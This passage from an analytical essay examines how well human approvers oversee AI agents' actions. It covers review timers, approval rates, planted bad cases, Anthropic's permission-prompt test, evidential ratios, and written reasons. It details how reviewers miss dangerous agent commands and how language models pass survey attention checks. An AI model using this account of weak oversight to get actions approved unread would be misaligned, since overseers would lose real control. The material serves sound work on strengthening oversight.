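In its filing, Cigna says the figure of 1.2 seconds is inaccurate and wouldn't support the patients' legal claims anyway, but it gives no other figure. The company says it built PxDx to speed up payment of properly coded claims, and that doctors can work efficiently under its policies because the policies already reflect the medical evidence. It told ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that it was incorrect to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that these reviews happen after the patient has received care.

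Appeals don't settle whether the denials were right. According to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health*, patients who appealed got about 80% of the decisions overturned, but in one document Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. If both figures are right, about 4% of all the denials were overturned on appeal, and nobody knows how many of the rest would have been. Patients who appealed probably had stronger cases than those who didn't. Some also sent in new information, so a doctor could have reviewed the original claim properly and still had the denial overturned.

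Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd dismissed their claim for the denied benefits but let part of the case continue, as Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reported. The surviving claims are that Cigna breached its duties in managing the health plans and violated California's unfair competition law. Drozd didn't decide how long the doctors spent on each claim.

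By August 24, 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and lawyers had questioned several of its witnesses under oath. The two sides proposed in a *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that the patients file their request to sue as a class by October 29, 2026, and that briefing on it continue until March 2027. The existing schedule set the trial for November 30, 2027. A similar case under way against Cigna in Connecticut shares witnesses and documents with this one.

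### Why a minimum time doesn't help much

The operator could keep Chen's approve button inactive for sixty seconds, but the delay might not make Chen read more. De Figueiredo and colleagues doubted that a timer would work for judges. Officers would wait longer for their warrants, but the judges might not spend any more time reading.

Chen can satisfy the rule by waiting without reading the request. Chen can also open twenty requests in separate browser tabs, wait one minute while all the timers run, and then sign all twenty. Each record would show more than sixty seconds. The ceiling on average time would expose this, because Chen signed twenty requests in perhaps two minutes, but a verifier who checked only the rule would miss it.

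A timer also removes evidence of careless approvals. A nine-second approval of a long contract would stand out in the record, but the timer makes the same approval take 61 seconds, so it looks like many careful ones. The verifier can still check how the times are distributed. If a large share of Chen's approvals arrive within two or three seconds after the button becomes active, Chen is probably waiting for the button and not reading. But someone who knows about this test can easily defeat it by waiting a little longer.

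A short timer may still be worth having to prevent accidental taps, but it is probably worse protection against rubber-stamping than quietly measuring approval times and asking about the shortest ones. Requiring written reasons would at least make approvers do more than wait. The Utah paper favors random audits, in which another judge reviews a sample of decisions.

### What an approval rate can tell a verifier

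The approval rate is the share of all requests that approvers approve. People often cite a high rate as proof of rubber-stamping, but a high rate is exactly what a careful approver produces when nearly all the requests are sound. If approvers never refuse a sound request, then:

approval rate = 1 − (share of requests that are bad × catch rate)

The catch rate is the share of bad requests that approvers refuse. Very different situations can lead to the same approval rate:

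| Bad requests | Catch rate | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 98% |
| 4% | 50% | 98% |
| 20% | 10% | 98% |

An approver who catches every bad request and one who misses nine in ten can have identical records. The verifier can't tell them apart without knowing how many of the requests were bad, and ordinary approval records don't include that number.

Even a careful approver may have a 100% approval rate if the number of requests is small. Suppose 2% of requests are bad and Chen catches all of them. The chance that a batch of fifty contains no bad request is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so Chen would often be right to approve all fifty. For 150 requests, the chance drops to about 5%, so 150 approvals without a refusal give the verifier some reason to be suspicious. This calculation holds only if the 2% is a sound estimate and bad requests arrive independently.

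The approval rate also depends on how an operator counts resubmissions. Utah's eventual approval rate of 98% includes applications that a judge refused and then approved after the officer corrected them. Those refusals may be examples of review working well, but the final figure doesn't distinguish these applications from ones approved on first submission. The first-submission rate of 93% is more informative. Similarly, if Chen refuses a wire because of a wrong account number and later approves the corrected version, the record should count one refusal and one approval.

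The approval rate can also be high because requesters have learned what gets approved. Utah's officers have good reason to file applications that judges will accept, and the authors think this explains much of the rate. They also think that judges working this fast miss some bad applications. Both are probably true, but we can't tell from the rate how much each contributes.

A verifier can compare approval rates between approvers to decide whose decisions to read first. Some Utah judges approved nearly every application, while others in the same district approved less than 80%. If they received similar applications, either the lenient judges approved bad ones or the strict judges rejected good ones, though the rates alone don't show which.

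However, the judges may not have received similar applications. Several officers said they sometimes held an application back until a more favorable judge came on duty. If officers save their weakest applications for lenient judges, those judges should be refusing more than their colleagues, so their high approval rates are even more worrying. An operator, or an agent that can choose where its requests go, could do the same with Chen and the other controllers. The record should show who assigned each request to an approver and by what rule. Random assignment would be best, because lasting differences in approval rates would then have to come from the approvers.

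Even with random assignment, the verifier wouldn't know how many requests were bad. To find out, someone has to examine a sample of the requests independently, as the Utah study did with its 231 warrants, or insert some requests known to be bad.

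## Testing approvers with planted bad cases

A planted case is a request that a tester knows should be refused and puts in an approver's ordinary queue. For example, Jordan Chen might receive a request to wire $180,000 to a familiar supplier, with an account number that doesn't match the attached invoice. The tester records a catch if Chen refuses the request and a miss if Chen approves it. Over many such cases, the share Chen refuses estimates Chen's catch rate, which ordinary approval records don't include.

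Approving a planted wire must not release any money. In Schrock's format, the payment system can issue the random value that identifies each authorization attempt, so it could void that value for the planted wire before Chen sees the request. Chen's device would still produce a genuine signature, but the payment system would never accept it. Cancelling the approval afterward would be much riskier, because a usable approval of a bad wire would exist until then.

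Catching a planted case can also cause trouble, because Chen may respond to a suspicious wire by calling the supplier or asking the bank to freeze an account. The software should therefore reveal the test as soon as Chen answers. The operator should also commit to the list of planted cases beforehand, for example by having an outside service timestamp a hash of it. Otherwise the operator could leave out the cases that Chen missed, or pass off a real fraudulent payment as a test. A verifier who distrusts the operator will also want to know who chose the cases.

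The tester has to count refusals of ordinary requests as well, because a controller who refuses everything has a catch rate of 100%.

### Fictional threats in real baggage

Airports have tested their security staff this way since at least 2005. Software called threat image projection inserts a prerecorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who flags the item learns immediately that it was fake. Many countries require the system. EU rules require screeners at many airports to retrain and pass a test before returning to work if they fall below a minimum hit rate.

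*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the fictional threats. When 51 professional screeners rated 600 of the airport's images, 34% came out as unrealistic. In some, the software had put the weapon somewhere physically odd, such as through the heel of a shoe. Others showed something no attacker would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. At least one of these faults appeared in 65% of the images of loose items in trays, compared with 8% of the images of bags and suitcases.

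Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the hit rate probably overstates how often screeners would catch a real threat, because unrealistic images should be easier to spot. They still consider it a fair way to compare screeners, since those who do well on fictional threats also do better on a certification test. For Chen, a similar score would show which controllers need help but not how many bad wires get through.

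Published miss rates for baggage screeners run as high as 95%, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. That figure and the 12% miss rate for fictional threats come from different tests, so the difference between them doesn't measure anything. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that approvers miss real bad cases at the same rate as planted ones.

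### Rare targets and feedback

People miss things more often when those things are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites an artificial baggage task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a threat fell from 50% to 1%. The review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people also decide sooner that nothing is there when targets are rare. Comparing two account numbers is a different task from finding a knife in a picture of a suitcase, so the size of the effect may differ. But approvers are probably also more likely to miss fraudulent wires because they are rare.

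Planted cases make bad requests less rare, so they may improve the approvers' performance they are supposed to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a target letter among similar ones. The target appeared on only a tenth of the ordinary screens. In all four experiments, students found more of the targets on ordinary screens when the researchers added screens that always contained one. In the last experiment, detection rose from 68.7% to 74.4%, and false alarms stayed below 2%.

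That last experiment also tested feedback. Half the students learned after each planted screen where the target had been, and the other half couldn't tell planted screens from ordinary ones. Planting helped both groups, and the benefit didn't differ reliably between them. Becker and colleagues infer that the extra targets work mainly by making targets seem more common. They still recommend feedback, partly because someone who misses a planted target and never hears about it has no reason to think targets are common.

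Chen and Howe got a less encouraging result. They simulated breast screening in a laboratory, with a target on 4% of the images, and compared the usual two independent readers with a single reader who also saw many planted images, which raised the overall share of images with a target to 44%. Participants knew about the planted images in advance. In the experiment with more realistic tumors, the planted images increased both hits and false alarms, so participants became more willing to report a tumor without clearly getting better at recognizing one. In an approval system, the same shift would make approvers refuse more bad wires and more good ones.

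Both laboratory programs added far more targets than a company could, because a payment department would have little time for real work if nearly half the requests it handled were planted frauds.

### The test of 1,053 Claude Code users

A much larger test used Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic that can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

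The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The company's "auto mode", a classifier that decides whether to block each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused six that the classifier allowed. The rest of the breakdown follows by subtraction:

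| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of them. As a second check after the classifier, the testers would have stopped about 5% of the commands it missed.

The sample is large enough to give a narrow 95% confidence interval for the testers' catch rate, from about 12% to 16%. That rate may not apply to developers working on their own projects, though. The testers had no files of their own to lose, and some may have assumed that a command in a test environment couldn't hurt anyone. A developer whose own laptop was at risk would probably look harder. But the testers may also have caught more than developers would in ordinary work, because people who know they are being evaluated tend to take more care, and the command was supposed to be obviously dangerous.

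Each tester also saw only one planted case, so the average could mean that every tester catches about one dangerous command in seven, or that 14% of testers catch all of them and the rest catch none. Retraining or replacing the worst approvers would help in the second situation but do very little in the first.

The decline over a session is similarly ambiguous. Testers who reached fifty prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest, and if so, they might have done badly from the start. To separate fatigue from haste, an experimenter would have to plant cases both early and late in the same person's session.

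Anthropic published the result in an article announcing that auto mode would become the default for most individual and team plans, so it had an obvious interest in showing that the classifier does better than people. The article doesn't list the dangerous commands or give the number of harmless ones the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions. The comparison is incomplete without that number, because a classifier that blocked every command would also catch all the dangerous ones. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

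None of this suggests that the 13.6% catch rate was a fluke. Even if developers protecting their own work caught dangerous commands at three times that rate, they would still approve most of them. But the figure comes from paid testers reading coding prompts, and Chen's catch rate on wire transfers could be much higher or lower.

### Other tests with people in 2025 and 2026

People did considerably better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Americans who didn't work in the software industry supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. It proposed 18 actions, 11 that were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven that went beyond them. The 34 people who decided on every action approved 96 of the 238 excessive actions (40%), a catch rate of 60%. They also approved 94%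 of the necessary actions.

The catch rate depended heavily on the case. Of these 34 people, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post publicly that they were traveling. Counting the phone call as a miss may be harsh, since many people would find it helpful. Without that case, the catch rate rises to 68%.

Participants had some advantages over Anthropic's testers. They saw each action in plain language and answered only 18 prompts, more than a third of which should have been refused. They decided quickly, though, taking an average of 142 seconds for all 18, or about eight seconds each. This is further evidence that a short time to sign doesn't prove rubber-stamping.

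In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted subtler faults. They had 36 programmers use a coding agent to write short functions, some of which contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't detect. The programmers knew that the checks covered only basic functionality. They found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, a difference that the researchers hadn't noticed in their pilot.

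Most of the failures happened even though the programmers had done some checking. In 65 of the 71 tasks, they went beyond the compulsory step, but often they only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. In five tasks, they produced evidence that exposed the defect and then misread it. In 34 of the 43 tasks in which they failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. An approver's assurance that a request was fine is therefore weak evidence.

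*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied agents on websites with manipulative designs. The people supervising the agents almost always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked, such as before placing an order. This shows that people do sometimes read prompts, but placing an order is a natural moment to pause, and it comes up far less often than requests for permission to run a command.

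Testing reviewers this way would be slow at AI companies, because their staff check so little of what internal agents do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and its staff review about 50 of them. If one of those 50 were planted, the company would get one test result a week for its entire review staff.

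### How many planted cases are enough

Suppose Chen catches every planted case. How many does it take before a verifier can believe that Chen's catch rate is at least 90%? If the true rate is c, the chance of catching n cases in a row is:

chance of a perfect score = c^n

A controller who catches exactly 90% of planted bad cases has a 4.7% chance (0.9^29) of catching 29 in a row, and a worse controller has a smaller chance. So after 29 catches and no misses, a verifier can claim with 95% confidence that the controller catches at least 90%. A verifier who uses this rule will wrongly pass a controller below 90% at most one time in twenty.

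Testing to a higher standard takes many more cases. The table assumes Chen sees 50 requests a day, one of them planted, five days a week.

| Catch rate to establish | Planted cases, no misses | Time needed | Planted cases if Chen misses one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | About 6 weeks | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | About 12 weeks | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | About 14 months | 473 |

To establish a 99% catch rate, the tester has to plant 299 bad requests among nearly 15,000 in total. By the end of the test, Chen may be working with a different screen or agent, or have a new job title, so a company will seldom be able to claim a 99% catch rate for a named person. Poor performance shows up much sooner. If Chen misses five of the first ten bad requests, a catch rate of 90% is already very hard to believe.

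Planting five cases a day would shorten the fourteen months to twelve weeks. But a tenth of Chen's requests would then be fake, which would waste Chen's time and probably make Chen more alert than the real job would. The company could also pool several controllers' results, but the pooled figure would only describe the group, and the average could be good even if one controller was careless.

The tester should fix the number of cases in advance and report every controller's result. In a company with twenty controllers who each catch exactly 90% of planted cases, about one will get a perfect score on 29 cases by luck. If the company shows the verifier only that controller's record, the calculation is no longer valid.

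The arithmetic also holds only if the cases are independent and equally hard to catch. If all 29 cases have wrong amounts, a controller who never checks account numbers can still get a perfect score. Testing each kind of fault separately is safest, but it multiplies the time needed.

This conflicts with Schrock's advice to reserve signed approvals for rare, high-risk actions. An approver who sees only 50 requests a month, one of them planted, would need almost two and a half years to see 29 planted cases. Limiting requests is probably still right, but it makes the approvers whose decisions matter most the hardest to test.

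### What an approval is worth as evidence

A catch rate describes the approver, while a verifier usually wants to know about a request: given that Chen approved this wire, how likely is it to be bad? The evidential value of the approval depends on two probabilities, one for bad requests and one for good ones:

evidential ratio = chance of approving a bad request ÷ chance of approving a good request

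By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the ratio converts the odds before the approval into the odds after it:

odds that an approved request is bad = odds before approval × evidential ratio

An approval is strong evidence in the request's favor when the ratio is near 0 and carries no information when the ratio is 1.

Anthropic's testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands. A reasonable illustrative approval rate for good requests is 97%, the share of all permission prompts that Claude Code's users approve. The ratio of these rates is 0.864 ÷ 0.97, or 0.89. If 100 of every 10,000 requests are bad, the approvers would let through about 86 bad requests and 9,603 good ones, so approval would reduce the share of bad requests only from 1% to 0.89%. Even if every signature were valid, a verifier would learn almost nothing from them about whether the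 requests were sound.

The 86.4% comes from paid testers in an artificial environment, while the 97% comes from real users, whose prompts include an unknown number of bad ones. The result therefore illustrates the method but does not measure anyone's approvals. Yan's experiment provides both kinds of figure for the same people.

| Approver | Approves bad requests | Approves good requests | Evidential ratio | Bad share after approval, if 1% before |
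|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers, with 97% assumed for good requests | 86.4% | 97% | 0.89 | 0.89% |
| Yan's participants who decided on every action | 40.3% | 94.1% | 0.43 | 0.43% |
| Hypothetical controller with a 90% catch rate | 10% | 97% | 0.10 | 0.10% |
| Hypothetical controller who flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00% |

An approver who flips a coin refuses half of all bad requests, more than three times the catch rate of Anthropic's testers, but also refuses half of the good ones, so the approvals are worthless. A tester therefore also needs to measure how often an approver refuses good requests.

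Refusals can be informative even when approvals aren't. With the same illustrative figures, approvers refuse 13.6% of bad requests and 3% of good ones, so a refusal multiplies the odds that a request is bad by about 4.5. An operator who routinely overrides refusals ignores the more useful part of the record.

Adding a second approver helps less than it would if the two made their mistakes independently, because people tend to overlook the same things. Chen and Howe cite earlier research in which, when one searcher missed a target, the other usually missed it too. Two independent approvers, each with a ratio of 0.89, would have a combined ratio of 0.89 × 0.89, or 0.79. If the second approver always gives the same answer as the first, the ratio stays at 0.89.

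### Why a good score can mislead

Approvers may recognize planted cases without examining them. In a payment system, the giveaway could be a supplier with no payment history, an invoice number out of sequence or a description that doesn't sound like agent-recon-7. Chen could then catch the planted cases and still miss real fraud. The operator can check for this by giving experienced controllers a mix of real and planted requests, with the invoices removed, and asking them to pick out the fakes. If they do better than chance, the planted cases differ from real ones in some way besides the intended fault.

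Planted cases can also be too easy to spot. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that the prompt "python3 setup.py" looks like routine software installation, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. Planting a command to erase a disk won't show whether approvers open the script. The dangerous commands in Anthropic's study were clearly dangerous, so the approvers would probably have caught even fewer subtle ones.

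The cases that reach a person are often hard because software has already removed the easy ones. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) tested people who check the matches made by face recognition software. At the strictest setting studied, the software made fewer false matches, but the share that reviewers caught fell by more than half compared with looser settings. If Chen's company automatically blocks wires to unknown accounts, a planted wire to an unknown account tests a situation that Chen will never face. The operator should run planted cases through the same filters as real requests and discard any that the filters stop. Past frauds and near misses are a good source because they reached an approver.

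Even a realistic test may measure a level of alertness that doesn't last. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task just before had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. After participants saw their first-round results, they fixed 51% of defects, up from 28%, though practice may account for part of the increase. One participant said the results suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". An announced test week would probably make Chen more alert in much the same way.

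*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that how closely software practitioners oversee an agent varies with risk, trust and time pressure. A catch rate from a quiet week is therefore poor evidence of how well approvers check on the last day of the quarter. The tester should spread planted cases randomly across the year, including the busiest hours. A company that ends the program shouldn't keep quoting its results.

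Approvers can also learn to catch only the kinds of fault that testers plant. In the second experiment by Becker and colleagues, students searched for either of two letters. When every planted target was the same letter, they got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in the next experiment showed that this happened because students looked first at shapes that resembled the letter planted most often. If every planted wire has a wrong account number, Chen may become very good at comparing account numbers but still approve a wire with an inflated amount. Varying the faults helps, but only with kinds of fraud that the tester has thought of.

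Catching a planted case doesn't show that Chen understood the problem, either. Chen might refuse a planted wire because the tester made a typo, or because Chen has learned to refuse anything with a new account number. Both refusals would score the same as one based on recognizing that someone was impersonating the supplier.

### Drills with a false screen

The mismatch drills that Schrock recommends test whether approvers notice when the screen differs from the request they are about to sign. For example, the main screen might show the supplier's usual account while the request awaiting Chen's signature contains a different one. In an ordinary planted case, by contrast, the screen accurately shows a bad request.

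Chen can pass the drill only if the true details are available somewhere else, such as on a phone that receives them directly from the payment system. Without that second source, the drill would repeat the conditions of the Bybit theft, in which even a careful reader of the page couldn't have seen the problem. So the drill measures whether Chen compares the two displays. Anthropic's test was easier in this respect, because the dangerous text was on the screen and the testers only had to read it.

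Schrock is probably right to want the approvers' consent, because the operator is deceiving people about documents that carry their signatures. Chen could agree to drills in advance without knowing when they will happen. Consent probably makes approvers somewhat more alert, but secret drills would do more damage, because an approver who discovered one could reasonably question what every earlier signature had covered.

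Drills also give approvers an excuse for approving real fraud. After signing a fraudulent wire, Chen could claim to have noticed the mismatch but assumed it was a drill. The agreement should therefore require approvers to refuse and report every mismatch, even if they suspect a drill.

The drill software is a hazard because a thief who controlled it could show Chen a false account number. The payment system should void each drill's authorization before the false screen appears, and the drill software should be unable to create a request that the payment system would accept.

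## Asking approvers for reasons and answers

A planted wire shows whether Jordan Chen refuses a bad request, but not why. The simplest way to learn his reasons is to ask, as Thomas Cox did when he questioned Jeffrey Stephan about his foreclosure affidavits. An operator can ask before each signature, or ask about a sample of approvals afterward.

*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) points out that someone who understands nothing about an agent's output can satisfy a rule that only requires them to approve or reject it. The paper accepts that a one-word approval can follow real deliberation, provided the reasoning is on record and the approver has read it. It objects to approvals whose grounds nobody could retrieve.

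An operator can collect several kinds of evidence about those grounds. The times below are rough estimates.

| Evidence | What the operator records | Claim it supports | Cost to Chen | How to satisfy it without understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions before signing | Answers about the request | Chen read it and, if the questions are hard, understood it | Half a minute per request | Copy the answers from the screen or ask an AI |
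| Prediction | What Chen expects the wire to do | Chen understood it | A minute or more per request | Ask an AI, or learn the answer that is nearly always right |
| Written reason | Chen's grounds for approving | Chen understood it and deliberated | A few minutes per request | Paste a stock sentence or an AI's text |
| Oral explanation later | A recording or minutes of the questioning | Chen understood it and deliberated | Ten to ninety minutes, for a few requests | Study the file just before the interview |
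| Scrolling and gaze | What was on the screen and where Chen looked | Chen read it | No extra time, but constant surveillance | Look at the page without taking it in |

The operator can put Chen's answers into the authorization context, so that Chen's signature covers them and nobody can change them later without invalidating it. The context should also include the wording of the questions, because a reviewer can't judge the answers without it.

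### Questions and predictions

A typical attention check in a survey tells people to choose "disagree" for the third item. Passing it shows only that they read that line. Asking Chen for the wire amount has a similar limitation, since Chen can copy $2.4 million from the screen without looking at the account number.

A better question is one that Chen has to work out, such as how much the company will still owe the supplier after the wire. Chen needs the invoice and the payment history to predict this, and the operator can check the answer against the accounts. But if the balance falls to zero after nearly every payment, Chen will soon learn to type zero, so somebody has to keep writing new questions.

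Asking approvers why the agent acted as it did is less useful. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), it can be practically impossible to say why an agent chose a tool or changed its plan. Chen may not be at fault for being unable to explain why agent-recon-7 proposed the wire on Tuesday.

The same paper notes that people agree with an AI system's decision more often if they see it before forming their own. *DOCUEVAL* (2025), a tool for reviewing documents, requires reviewers to finish their own evaluation before they see the AI's. Chen could enter the amount and account number from the invoice before seeing the proposed wire. The entries would be good evidence that the invoice was compared with the wire, because Chen couldn't have copied them from the request. But Chen would be repeating part of the agent's work, so this is practical only for large payments.

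*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) provides some evidence that comprehension questions measure something relevant. The study compared four screens for approving agents' actions, with 120 decisions on unsafe proposals and 120 on harmless ones for each. The last column is the evidential ratio, the approval rate for unsafe proposals divided by the rate for harmless ones.

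| Screen | Comprehension | Unsafe approved | Harmless approved | Median time | Evidential ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 57.1% | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 0.60 |
| Action-grounded | 67.9% | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 0.48 |
| Chronological log | 76.7% | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 0.37 |
| Consequence-oriented | 81.7% | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 0.28 |

Comprehension and refusals of unsafe proposals rose together. But the researchers varied the screen, not the questions, so the result doesn't show that answering questions improves decisions. The averages also don't show whether the people who answered correctly were the ones who refused. The difference in comprehension between the best two screens could easily be due to chance, and both took considerably more work to use than the conventional one. Even with the best screen, people answered 82% of the questions correctly but still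 approved about a quarter of the unsafe proposals, so passing a comprehension check doesn't guarantee a good decision.

### Scrolling and gaze

Software can log which part of a page was visible, for how long, and whether Chen switched to another tab. An eye tracker can also record where Chen was looking. These data are most useful for refuting a claim. For example, if the invoice never appeared on the screen, Chen didn't compare it with the wire on screen, but may have used a paper copy.

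Gaze and scrolling records are much weaker as positive evidence that an approver read the page. Knowing that Chen looked at the account number for four seconds is more informative than knowing he took a long time to sign, but most people have reached the bottom of a page and realized they took in none of it. Scrolling is weaker still, because Chen can drag the page to the end in a second. If an operator unlocks the approval button only after a full scroll, that requirement has the same faults as a timer.

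Eye-tracking logs, like review times, are only as reliable as the software that records them. Tracking someone's eyes all day is also intrusive, and probably hard to justify for evidence that shows at most that they read the material.

### The proposal for Utah judges

Written reasons should show more, since the approver has to think of them. In 2019, the Utah Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers and the Libertas Institute, a libertarian think tank, wanted Utah's judges to give reasons for every warrant they approved. Libertas had obtained data on the judges' short review times. The Salt Lake Tribune reported that the bill, which state representative Brian King was to sponsor, would require judges to identify the part of the application that showed probable cause by writing it down, highlighting it, or copying and pasting it.

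The Libertas Institute argued that probable cause is already a low standard, so a superficial review makes injustice too easy. Steven Burton of the defense lawyers' association told the Tribune that judges who don't read a warrant carefully are right only by chance, even when the evidence is sufficient. A written reason would give the person whose home the police searched something specific to challenge.

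Court officials objected to the proposal. Michael Drechsel, an assistant state court administrator, said the important question was whether judges approved warrants without probable cause, and the courts hadn't seen that happen. Judge Todd Shaughnessy called the proposal "a solution in search of a problem". He cited earlier phone calls from officers and near-identical affidavits, sometimes as many as 70 for one crime scene, and said he reads only the new parts of these.

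Shaughnessy's examples are good reasons not to conclude much from a short review, but they are a weak argument against asking for written reasons, because a judge who already knows the case can explain it in a sentence. Drechsel's point is stronger, although the courts would be unlikely to see bad approvals unless someone looked for them.

A more serious problem is that judges could have complied without thinking. De Figueiredo and colleagues found many warrants with missing addresses, bad grammar or confusing text, most often because the judge appeared to have reused the officer's exact words. In the rose gold iPhone case, the judge seems to have accepted the fields the officer had already filled in. A judge who copies the warrant without reading it can also copy the reason. Highlighting is a little better, because a verifier can check whether the marked passage supports the search.

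Nobody had drafted the bill by August 2019, and the idea seems never to have been adopted. Utah Courts' *Rules of Criminal Procedure*, as printed on November 3, 2026, still contain the search warrant rule that took effect in November 2014. It requires specific findings in a few situations, such as entry without notice, but imposes no general duty to explain an approval. The dispute over review times was still going on in April 2026, when members of the judiciary questioned the Harvard study's conclusions, according to KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026).

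### Canned text in medical records

Medicare, the US health insurance program for older and disabled people, has a rule against stock reasons. In teaching hospitals, residents (doctors in training) treat patients under a teaching physician. Medicare pays that physician for a resident's work if the physician was present for its critical or key parts, according to *Guidelines for Teaching Physicians, Interns & Residents* (2024), a booklet from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. Physicians therefore have to document that they took part.

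In electronic records, they can do this with a macro, which Palmetto GBA's *Teaching Physicians* describes as a command that automatically generates predetermined text. Medicare allows macros within limits, which UBMD, a group of medical practices in Buffalo, restated in 2025. The physician must add the macro personally in a password-protected system, either the resident or the physician must add customized information, and the note must describe the specific services for that patient on that date. If both the resident and the physician use only macros, the documentation is insufficient, according to the *Teaching Physician Guidelines FAQ* from ACEP, the US college of emergency physicians.

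The macro rule is guidance, and the regulation itself is more general. The January 2025 text of FindLaw's *Physician fee schedule payment for services of teaching physicians* allows either the physician's notes or other records permitted by a separate section to demonstrate presence.

The rule lets either doctor supply the customized part, so the resident can write everything specific while the physician, whose involvement is in question, adds only canned text. Applied to Chen's wire, it would let agent-recon-7 describe the payment while Chen attached only a stock sentence. A company that borrows the rule should require the approver to supply the specific content.

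In practice, approvers' statements can contain little specific content. AAPC's *Boilerplate Answers on Teaching Physicians Notes Could Boil Away Your Pay*, from a trade body for medical billing staff, warns that "reviewed, rounded, agree" is not enough. But The Hospitalist lists statements that Medicare reviewers accept, and one says only that the physician saw the patient with the resident and agrees with the resident's findings and plan, which would fit thousands of patients. The University of Virginia's *Teaching Physician Documentation* (2024) recommends a sentence with a blank where surgeons name the key portions of the operation they attended, but a surgeon who performs the same operation every day can fill it in with the same words each time.

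Medicare wants to know whether the physician was present, which colleagues can confirm or deny. It is much harder to check whether the physician was thinking about the patient. CodingIntel's *Teaching Physician Rules* mentions an audit by a private contractor to check that teaching physicians don't overreport their use of trainees. An audit of notes can find missing words, but it can't show whether a physician considered a statement or wrote it out of habit.

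### When a machine writes the answer

Chen may not have composed the answer at all. The value of an answer as evidence depends on how much more likely it is to come from someone who understands:

strength of an answer = chance that someone who understands gives it ÷ chance that someone who doesn't gives it

Suppose controllers who understand a wire transfer answer a four-option question about it correctly 95% of the time, and those who don't understand it guess and are right 25% of the time. A correct answer then multiplies the odds that a controller understands the transfer by 0.95 ÷ 0.25, or 3.8, and three correct answers to independent questions multiply them by about 55. But if the controllers who don't understand paste the questions into an AI that is also right 95% of the time, correct answers don't change the odds, however many questions the operator adds.

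Survey researchers have run into this problem because they pay strangers to answer questions without supervision. In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) ran three small, freely available language models through a test survey 200 times each. The models passed the attention checks on both the text page and the image page in every run. The survey's code helped them by labeling each field and option in a form software could read. Hiding the labels might stop a small model, but much stronger ones are widely available.

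Those runs involved no human respondent. An approval still needs someone to touch Chen's device, but Chen can do that after an AI has filled in the form. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) looked for AI-assisted answers from 250 people who took a privacy survey in summer 2025. They suspected AI help in under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk, two websites where people do small paid tasks. Every participant had had more than 98% of their past work accepted. These figures are estimates because Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used AI.

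The answers suspected of AI use were longer and more detailed than the others, so a verifier who takes detail as a sign of thought will tend to prefer machine-written reasons. People and software are poor at recognizing machine-written text, and Xu and Malkin got better results from records of copying and pasting. Such a record could support a claim that Chen typed the reason, but Chen could have been retyping text from a phone. Blocking copy and paste made the answers on Mechanical Turk worse. On Prolific, there was no suspected AI use after a polite request not to use it, and such a request may be the easiest thing for an operator to try.

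Controllers' rate of AI use could be very different from that of strangers paid $1.25 for a survey. Controllers have more to lose if caught, but they also face the same questions every day. Even a reason clearly written by an AI doesn't prove that Chen was careless, since Chen may have thought about the wire and asked for help with the wording.

If the aim is just to pay the correct supplier, it may not matter who answers, as long as Chen and the assistant together get it right. But if the company requires Chen's approval as a check on an AI agent, an answer from another AI, perhaps the same model, isn't an independent check.

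### Asking in person

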